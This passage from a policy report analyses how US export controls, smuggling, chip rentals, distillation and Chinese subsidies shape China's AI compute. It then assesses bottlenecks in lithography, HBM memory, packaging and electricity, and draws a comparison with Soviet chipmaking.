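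### From banning chips to restricting rentals

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* dates the Biden administration's main steps to October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The Trump administration has since tightened some rules and loosened others.

| Date | What the United States restricted | What remained possible |
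|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and advanced chipmaking equipment | Buying the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to stay under the limits |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800 | Buying the H20, which calculates more slowly but runs trained models well |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, and more equipment | Using stockpiled memory |
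| January 2025 | Orders to chip factories from companies that might be fronts for Chinese designers | Using chips already obtained this way |
| April 2025 | The H20 | Washington allowed sales again in July |
| November 2026 | Large-scale rental of advanced chips outside China | Smaller rentals |

Chinese companies used these gaps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Chinese firms could buy legally until October 2023. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises US officials for taking months to act on such gaps despite warnings.

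Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, also got around the controls by using other companies to order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates the total at 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. Huawei's Ascend 910B contains one die and its 910C contains two. Based on Epoch AI's sales estimates, the TSMC dies would have been enough for every 910B and 910C that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Huawei also made dies in China, so not all of those chips used TSMC dies, but much of China's "domestic" compute probably came from Taiwan.

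In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls on the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that BIS now considers each application for a licence to sell the chip to China separately, instead of presuming that it will refuse. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by then, which is about as much compute as OpenAI has.

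Few of the Nvidia H200 chips meant for China seem to have arrived. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, and that Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China even though it had some American licences.

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad. Previously, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception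 for American companies there.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training Grok 4 on that many chips would take 37 years.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

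### How much more do Chinese developers pay?

The best-documented premiums are for smuggled chips. In June 2023, Reuters found dealers in Shenzhen selling Nvidia's A100 chip for $20,000, about twice the usual price. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that servers with eight of the newer B200 chips were selling in China for up to $489,000, about 50 percent more than in the United States. Dealers offer no warranty or support, so the real premium is somewhat higher.

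AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without controls. Given the share of development costs that Cottier and colleagues found goes to hardware, this would raise the total cost of developing a model by 28 to 40 percent. A developer with a fixed budget would lose about four months if algorithms improve threefold a year.

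Huawei's chips are harder to price because Huawei uses many of them in its own data centres, but one of these, near Horinger in Inner Mongolia, allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That comes to $79,000 per H100-equivalent.

For comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. At the typical American cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, each H100-equivalent there would cost about $32,000. Horinger's compute is therefore about two and a half times as expensive, and it uses two and a half times as much electricity per H100-equivalent. Some of the difference is due to Colossus 2's newer chips, but Huawei's chips are behind partly because of the controls.

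Training on Chinese chips also takes more engineering work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for the next few years and accept higher costs when they can't get them. Huawei's chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, according to SemiAnalysis.

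Some buyers can't get chips even if they pay the listed price. According to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues, SMIC, the main Chinese factory for advanced chips, is running at 98 percent of its capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. With supply this tight, offering more money mainly changes which buyers get chips first.

### How much compute does China have?

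Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Horinger with Colossus 2 in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that calculated how much power the chips inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings, assuming four months between sale and installation.

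This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have 7 percent of the compute in Colossus 2. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the upper end is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

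Huawei's total sales are also small by American standards. By the end of March 2026, it had sold about 907,000 910C chips, equal in compute to roughly 690,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has over 60 percent more compute than all of these chips combined. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

Comparisons of single data centres can exaggerate the gap, since Chinese companies might spread their chips over more sites. Estimates for the two countries as a whole range from five to nine times:

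- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine to one for October 2026.
- Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives roughly seven to one for November 2026.

One reason for the spread is that Chinese companies use many chips outside China. They rent about 30 percent of their AI compute from overseas data centres, according to a Hutong Research estimate that Kok and colleagues cite. If Chinese firms' total compute is a sixth of America's, their compute inside China is only about a ninth of America's.

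China has no comparable shortage of buildings or power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. Not all of these data centres hold AI chips, but China has more than 40 percent of America's data-centre capacity and only about a seventh of its AI compute, so it is mainly short of chips.

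### How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. More recent estimates are much higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this is equivalent to at least a million H100s.

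Part of their evidence comes from customs data. China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made, so a server shipped through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Ordinary servers are legal and could in principle make up most of these imports, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive.

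Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. That would probably buy less than half a gigawatt of AI servers, so their larger figure depends on earlier years and on private data, which they sell to subscribers. The customs data is good evidence of large-scale smuggling but weaker evidence for the exact amount.

If the larger figure is right, smuggled chips could make up almost a third of Chinese developers' compute. IFP projected that Chinese firms would rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026. If that is 30 percent of their compute, the total is around 3.3 million, and smuggling and rentals together would provide more than half of it.

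For much of their history, the controls have done more to raise the price of American compute for Chinese developers than to block access to it, but that is now changing. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist in November. One of them was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in the region.

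### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put China's lag in AI at three to nine months. AI Futures Project expects three to six months, Freedom Frequency gives six to nine, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says several months or more. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine months under the latest restrictions.

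A lag of this size is compatible with a large compute gap. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a developer with a seventh of the compute should be about nine months behind. But this assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the largest training runs differ as much as the national totals. AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many users, so a Chinese company that concentrates on one model could come closer to its American rivals.

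The quality of the best model is also only a partial measure of the effect of export controls, which RAND argues affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country can train one excellent model and still lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or to run thousands of experiments for the next one. Parrack expects the supply of chips to become more important, because a country with more chips will be able to run more AI systems as researchers.

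### Can distillation replace compute?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it.

DeepSeek demonstrated the savings in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), which compared two ways of improving a mid-sized model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy by rewarding correct answers to practice problems, a method that takes a lot of compute. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own, much larger R1 model. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, and the second solved 73 percent.

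DeepSeek added that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more training. Distillation therefore helps a developer catch up but does little to help it take the lead. The developer also still needs chips to run the finished model.

Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

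Raising the price would hardly discourage distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $25 per million tokens, they would cost $800,000 in total. American companies therefore try to block access by detecting and closing suspicious accounts. Anthropic wants policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls, though it competes with the companies this would hurt.

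### What has Beijing spent in response?

The Chinese government has responded with money, cheap electricity and pressure to buy Chinese chips.

| Instrument | Size |
|---|---|
| Third phase of the national chip fund (May 2024) | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion |
| National AI investment fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion |
| Bank of China financing for AI companies (January 2025) | 1 trillion yuan over five years, about $140 billion |
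| Shanghai vouchers that pay part of a company's compute bill (July 2025) | 600 million yuan, about $84 million |
| Local power discounts for data centres with Chinese chips (2025) | Up to half the electricity bill |

These sums include loans and investments that the state hopes to recover, so they overstate the subsidy. The vouchers, which reduce the price of compute most directly, are tiny. Shanghai's vouchers would cover about a sixth of the compute for a training run like Grok 4's. The power discounts mostly offset the higher electricity use of Chinese chips.

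The Chinese government aims to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). That is about half a percent of China's GDP a year, a slightly larger share than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. However, Chinese investment plans often combine public money with spending by private companies, so some of the $532 billion may be private.

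The target is also less ambitious than it sounds. If it counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, 9,800 exaflops equals about ten million H100s. That would give the whole country around nine times as much compute in 2030 as Colossus 2 has now.

Beijing has also made AI more expensive for its own companies. In 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20 and, according to Reuters, required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. It then held back the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong during a severe shortage. A government that wanted the best AI models as soon as possible would have let these chips in. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI development in return for a stronger chip industry.

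### Is Chinese AI a state project?

Private companies train most of China's leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for AI mainly with revenue from shopping, games and advertising. The state helps them and can give them orders, but they still have to watch their costs.

In response to the November rule, Tencent's president said that reduced access to compute could delay a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Banks also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they may have to rent chips from larger rivals.

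Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft's AI capital spending was about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If they paid 60 percent more per unit of compute, they got about a sixth as much compute, which is close to the measured gap.

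On these figures, low spending explains more of the gap than high prices do. But the two effects are hard to separate, because a company that cannot get chips spends less on them. Brookings attributes the difficulties of Chinese start-ups to both export controls and limited capital.

Beijing has not so far treated frontier AI as it once treated the atomic bomb. If it did, it could make up much of the difference in spending. Its most determined effort is in chipmaking, where state funds have supported factories for more than a decade. The effects of the export controls are therefore good evidence of how higher costs affect private companies with state backing, but weaker evidence of what would happen if Beijing took over training, gathered the companies' chips in one place and paid whatever was necessary.

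### What would stricter enforcement do?

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, published two scenarios in December 2026. Both compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad.

In the looser scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. In the stricter scenario, the United States enforces its limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap then widens from 6 times to 12 times in 2027.

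| Scenario | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The effect of export controls by 2030 depends heavily on how many chips China can make. Strict enforcement makes a large difference if Chinese factories produce few, because Chinese companies then have few other sources of compute.

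Rhodium Group thinks an outcome between the two scenarios is most likely. The White House fears Chinese retaliation, and its advisers disagree. Both scenarios also assume that the United States can control smuggling and rentals, which it has not managed so far.

If training compute and algorithms keep improving at the rates above, doubling the compute gap would add only about three months to the lag of Chinese models. It would have a larger effect on China's capacity to run models, since half as many chips can serve about half as many users.

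### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Supporters of the controls point to the compute gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's AI chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. On this view, selling chips to China would quickly undo much of what the controls have achieved.

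Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build an industry that will eventually escape American influence. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time, but says Chinese firms learned to make progress with less hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company once had 95 percent of the Chinese AI chip market. By 2025 its share was 55 percent, according to Hutong Research. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

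Both sides could be right, because the controls may slow China's AI development for several years and strengthen its chip industry after that. A few years of scarcity could be decisive if the most important advances in AI come by 2028, but a strong Chinese chip industry could matter more if they come in the late 2030s.

Rhodium Group's figures suggest that the risk of a backlash is limited until 2030. Even if strict enforcement were the only reason China's factories succeeded, and they would do badly under looser controls, the gap in 2030 would be five times in either case, and strict enforcement would still produce a wider gap in 2027. The critics' case is stronger for the years after 2030, when the factories would continue to grow.

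It is also unclear how much of China's push for self-reliance the controls caused. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan set targets for domestic chips in 2015, seven years before the controls on AI chips. If the controls were the main cause, relaxing them should weaken the push. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale in 2025, and held back shipments of the H200 after Washington allowed its sale in 2026. This suggests that looser controls would no longer make China give up on its own chips, although Beijing might trust American supplies more if Washington changed its rules less often.

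The next year should provide better evidence. If the November rule works, Chinese companies should release fewer large models and fall further behind during 2027. If they keep pace using Chinese chips, the critics' case will look stronger. However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Washington and the American labs acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month, so any of the three actions could be the main cause of a slowdown.

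## Which physical shortages can money not quickly remove?

If Beijing took over AI training, it could outbid every Chinese company for chips, but it could not quickly make Chinese factories produce more of them. A state project with unlimited money still has to wait for machines, factories and power lines, and foreign governments can stop it from buying the best machines.

### A test for a binding shortage

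A shortage is more likely to be a binding limit if it meets several of these conditions:

- Only a few suppliers exist, and they refuse to sell or have nothing left to sell.
- No close substitute does the same job.
- New supply takes years to build.
- The project has only small stocks.
- Making the product takes know-how that the project can't quickly buy, copy or steal.

Stocks matter because they can carry a project through the wait for new supply:

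gap in supply = years until new supply arrives − (stock ÷ yearly use)

Suppose a project uses 1 million memory stacks a year and has 2 million in storage. It won't run out if a new factory takes 18 months, but if the factory takes five years, the project will have a three-year gap. Halving its use would make the stock last four years and shorten that gap to one year.

Unexpected finds can also ease a shortage. The Soviet uranium shortage of 1945 met most of these conditions until the Red Army found several hundred tonnes in Germany.

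### What an AI data centre needs

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, called immersion machines, focus it through a thin layer of water. The factory cuts each wafer into dies, and a packaging plant joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make a finished chip. The chip needs a data centre and electricity to run.

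The table applies the test to China in late 2026.

| Input | Main suppliers | What China can use instead | When new supply could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML only | DUV machines, with more steps per chip | 2028 at the earliest, perhaps the late 2030s |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, with about 99% of the market | Machines it already owns | About 20 domestic machines planned for 2027 |
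| Advanced AI dies | TSMC, and SMIC inside China | Stockpiled TSMC dies | Gradually, over several years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stockpiled and smuggled memory | Larger domestic volumes in 2027 |
| Packaging | TSMC and several others | Domestic packaging plants | One to two years |
| Data centres | Many builders | Existing data centres | About two years per gigawatt |
| Electricity | Local grids and power plants | On-site generators | Months to several years, depending on the grid |

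The first four inputs come closest to passing the test. They depend on few suppliers, and each requires skills that engineers mostly learn by running a production line.

### Lithography

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), each machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out of the country since.

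China makes AI chips without EUV by printing each fine pattern in several passes with DUV machines, a technique called multipatterning. This lets the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reach the "7-nanometre" generation, which TSMC began producing in 2018, but TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the lack of EUV leaves China with fewer and weaker chips.

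The supply of DUV lithography machines limits how far China can expand chip production. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy some older immersion models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, planned to make around five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. By July, Aishengna had delivered its first five for testing in chip factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Many critical parts in Aishengna's machines come from Japan, which could stop selling them.

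Machines already in China also need maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban ASML and others from servicing immersion lithography machines at five leading Chinese chip companies. A servicing ban could reduce China's chip output, whereas a ban on new machines only slows its growth. Chinese factories have prepared for a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

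China also has an EUV programme. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produces EUV light but had not printed a wafer as of August 2026. More than 3,000 researchers work on the programme. Beijing wants working chips by 2028, while Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

One obstacle is the power of the light source, because weaker light takes longer to print each wafer. ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600 watts, and a group in Harbin has reached around 100. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt prototype. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. Some Chinese announcements have also proved unreliable. State media once reported that a DUV machine had been successfully developed,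 then deleted the claim, and no factory ever used the machine.

Low and colleagues expect a much longer wait for Chinese EUV machines than Beijing does. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. Low and colleagues add a similar gap of 12 to 14 years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype, and estimate that chipmakers will start using Chinese EUV machines commercially between 2037 and 2039. The same approach gives about 2035 for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips.

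These dates and Beijing's refer to different milestones, so they conflict less than they seem to. Beijing's target is a machine that can make chips, whereas Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial production. A few slow, unreliable machines might be worth having for a state project long before a company could make money from them.

The forecast also depends on the history of a single company, and China could move faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, a step that Chinese engineers can skip. They can also draw on stolen secrets, former ASML employees, used ASML parts and increasingly capable AI to help with research. However, ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already among the world's best, while Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals that even China's DUV machines need.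 Low and colleagues consider the effect of AI very uncertain, and it could make their dates several years too late. Engineers would still have to test the machines on real wafers, which takes time.

### Yields and Huawei's output

A chip factory's yield is the share of its dies that work. If a wafer holds 60 dies and the yield is 40 percent, the factory gets 24 working dies. At 80 percent, it would get 48 from the same machines.

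Money can buy more wafers only if the factory has spare machines, and SMIC is already running close to full capacity. Engineers raise yields by processing many wafers, finding the faults and adjusting hundreds of steps. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier. This doubling suggests that low yields do not last, although each further improvement is usually harder.

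Outsiders have found Huawei's output hard to predict. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that by March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 units of its 910C chip alone. Many of those contained dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. A stockpile like that can hide a shortage in domestic production, so the sales figure doesn't show that Chinese factories could have made all the chips.

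### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. Since the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024, Chinese companies have bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

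China also had a large stock of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each. The 907,000 of these chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would have used more than 7 million stacks, leaving enough for about 700,000 more chips, or fewer if other Chinese chip designers used some.

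To replace this stock, China depends mainly on CXMT, its largest memory maker. Reports from late 2026 disagree about how far CXMT has got with HBM3E, the version of HBM in many of today's AI chips:

| Date | Report | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Reuters' sources expect limited production within two months | 20–30% |
| 25 November | Tom's Hardware finds no Chinese maker with HBM in volume yet | Not given |
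| About 3 December | The investment bank Nomura estimates yield after final testing | About 25% |
| 5 December | The investment bank Morgan Stanley dates volume production to November | About 40% |

Popa relayed the October figures, and the November assessment comes from Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Both banks' estimates appear in 林 (2026), *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*.

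Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. "Volume production" has no agreed threshold, and Morgan Stanley may have measured yield before final testing. Stacking also magnifies small differences in the yield of each layer. If each layer in a stack of eight memory dies has an 89 percent chance of working, about 39 percent of stacks work (0.89^8). If the chance is 84 percent, about 25 percent do. SK Hynix's yield of around 70 percent would require about 96 percent per layer.

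Production has therefore probably begun, but most of CXMT's output is still unusable, which is normal for a new product. Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of 10 to 20 percent when they started making HBM3E in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to reach yields of 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027.

Even on that optimistic view, China will remain short of HBM. Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese HBM3E output in 2027 will supply about 800,000 AI chips, less than a fifth of the number China will ship. If that estimate assumes an average yield of 60 percent and CXMT's yield stays at 25 percent, the output would supply only about 330,000 chips. One of Reuters' sources also said CXMT's memory performs more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, so it may be slower than its name suggests.

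Huawei might have a source of HBM other than CXMT. Downing reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, so estimates based on CXMT alone could understate China's supply.

CXMT's earlier plans were more ambitious. Digital Today reported that the company would devote 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to the older HBM3, with mass production by the end of 2026. CXMT had the money for a 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion) plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, but the plant's completion still slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year.

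Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* points out that this kind of assembly could limit HBM output even if CXMT makes good memory dies. Joining finished HBM to processor dies is a separate step, and TSMC's lack of capacity for it held Nvidia back in 2023. TSMC more than doubled that capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. Money can therefore relieve a packaging shortage more easily than a lithography shortage, since a company that can buy the packaging equipment can end most of the shortage in a year or two.

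### Data centres and electricity

Money can speed up data-centre construction if a suitable building already exists. In 2024, xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. It used mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

Electricity limits a project more in a small country than in a large one. Running Colossus 2 at its full 946 megawatts for a year would take about 8.3 terawatt-hours, not counting cooling. That is less than 0.1 percent of China's electricity use and about 0.2 percent of America's, but more than a quarter of Ireland's. Data centres already use over a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years from 2021 the country's grid operator largely refused to connect new ones around Dublin.

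Large countries can also have local shortages, since a data centre needs power lines and transformers as well as power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre hub, warned that big new data centres might wait up to seven years to be connected.

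China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which on average produces far less than its rated capacity, but the difference is still large. China can therefore use cheap, plentiful electricity to make up for less efficient chips, as Huawei's data centre at Horinger does.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay in getting a grid connection costs a data centre's owner more than a doubling of the electricity price, so the wait can matter more than the price of power. Developers therefore buy gas turbines, batteries and fuel cells to avoid the queue, even when these cost more than grid power. But turbines have become scarce too. By late 2025 GE Vernova, one of three main makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly all it could produce through 2028.

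A government can put its own project at the front of the queue for electricity or take over data centres that already have power. The United States has about 56 gigawatts of such data centres, so a one-gigawatt project would need less than 2 percent of that capacity. Ireland's government could also prioritise a project of that size, but it would have to take a large share of the country's electricity from other users. In a large country, electricity limits the growth of the whole AI industry more than it limits one priority project.

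### Soviet microelectronics

The Soviet Union is the best historical test of whether a determined state can overcome a chip shortage. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. The controls covered computers, advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Soviet leaders gave chips high priority because missiles, aircraft and radar depended on them. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev approved plans to make Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, the centre of the industry. The historian Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) how a Soviet student brought home a Texas Instruments integrated circuit. Alexander Shokin, the minister in charge, ordered engineers to copy it exactly. In the early 1970s the Soviet bloc began producing copies of IBM's System/360 computers, which had first reached customers in 1965.

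Espionage supported this strategy. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer secretly working for France, handed over about 4,000 documents that revealed a huge Soviet programme for collecting Western technology. Soviet agents also used front companies in neutral countries to buy chipmaking machines. But stolen technology was not always reliable. Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the White House, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that the CIA used Vetrov's information to feed the Soviets defective chips and designs.

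None of this closed the gap. A 1985 CIA study that Miller describes found that the Soviets regularly produced copies of Intel and Motorola microprocessors, but always about five years late. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a five-year-old chip has less than a fifth as many as a new one.

The Soviet bloc found it even harder to make chips in quantity. In September 1988, East German officials presented samples of a one-megabit memory chip to their leader, Erich Honecker, about two years after Japanese companies began mass production. East Germany had spent billions of marks on microelectronics and smuggled in Western equipment, but its factories still weren't making the chip in large numbers when the state collapsed.

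Copying was one reason for the lag. A Soviet team could start only after the original chip existed, and by the time the team had finished, American companies had newer chips. Engineers also couldn't learn from a stolen chip alone how to manufacture it. Factories needed extremely pure chemicals, precise machines and staff who knew how to correct faults. Smugglers could deliver a machine, but the manufacturer would not train its operators or send spare parts.

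Soviet chipmakers also had less practice. American and Japanese companies sold millions of chips for calculators, televisions and computers, and used the revenue and experience to improve the next generation. The main Soviet customer was the military, which needed far fewer.

The effects of CoCom's export controls are hard to separate from those of central planning. Soviet industry also lagged in many consumer goods that CoCom did not restrict, so its chip industry would probably have lagged even without the controls. The Soviet case is strong evidence that state priority and espionage are not enough to catch up in chipmaking, but weaker evidence that export controls caused the lag.

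China is in a better position than the Soviet Union was. It has competitive private companies, engineers who have worked at leading foreign firms, and an enormous market for phones, cars and data centres. The memory chipmaker CXMT, founded in 2016, grew with the help of technology transfer, experienced recruits and patient state investment, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 percent of global revenue from ordinary memory chips. The Soviet chip industry never had comparable success in world markets.

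### Does a shortage stop a project or cap its size?

The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear missiles despite its poor chips. A missile needs only a limited number of chips, and engineers can design around weaker ones. The shortage of good chips made Soviet weapons less accurate and computers scarce, but it did not stop the missile programme.

A shortage stops a project if the project cannot get the minimum it needs, and otherwise limits the project's size. A country with no chip factory and no way to import, rent or smuggle AI chips could not train a frontier model. China makes or obtains large numbers of chips, so its shortages limit the size of its projects rather than stop them.

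Such a cap can still leave enough chips for large training runs, as the forecast for HBM shows. The sales figures above imply that a Huawei 910C has about three quarters of an H100's computing power, so repeating the Grok 4 training run in 100 days would take roughly 130,000 of them. If the 800,000 chips that could be made with Chinese HBM in 2027 were similar to the 910C, they would be enough for six such runs at once. A shortage that hurts the whole industry may therefore hardly affect one project that gets first choice of the chips.

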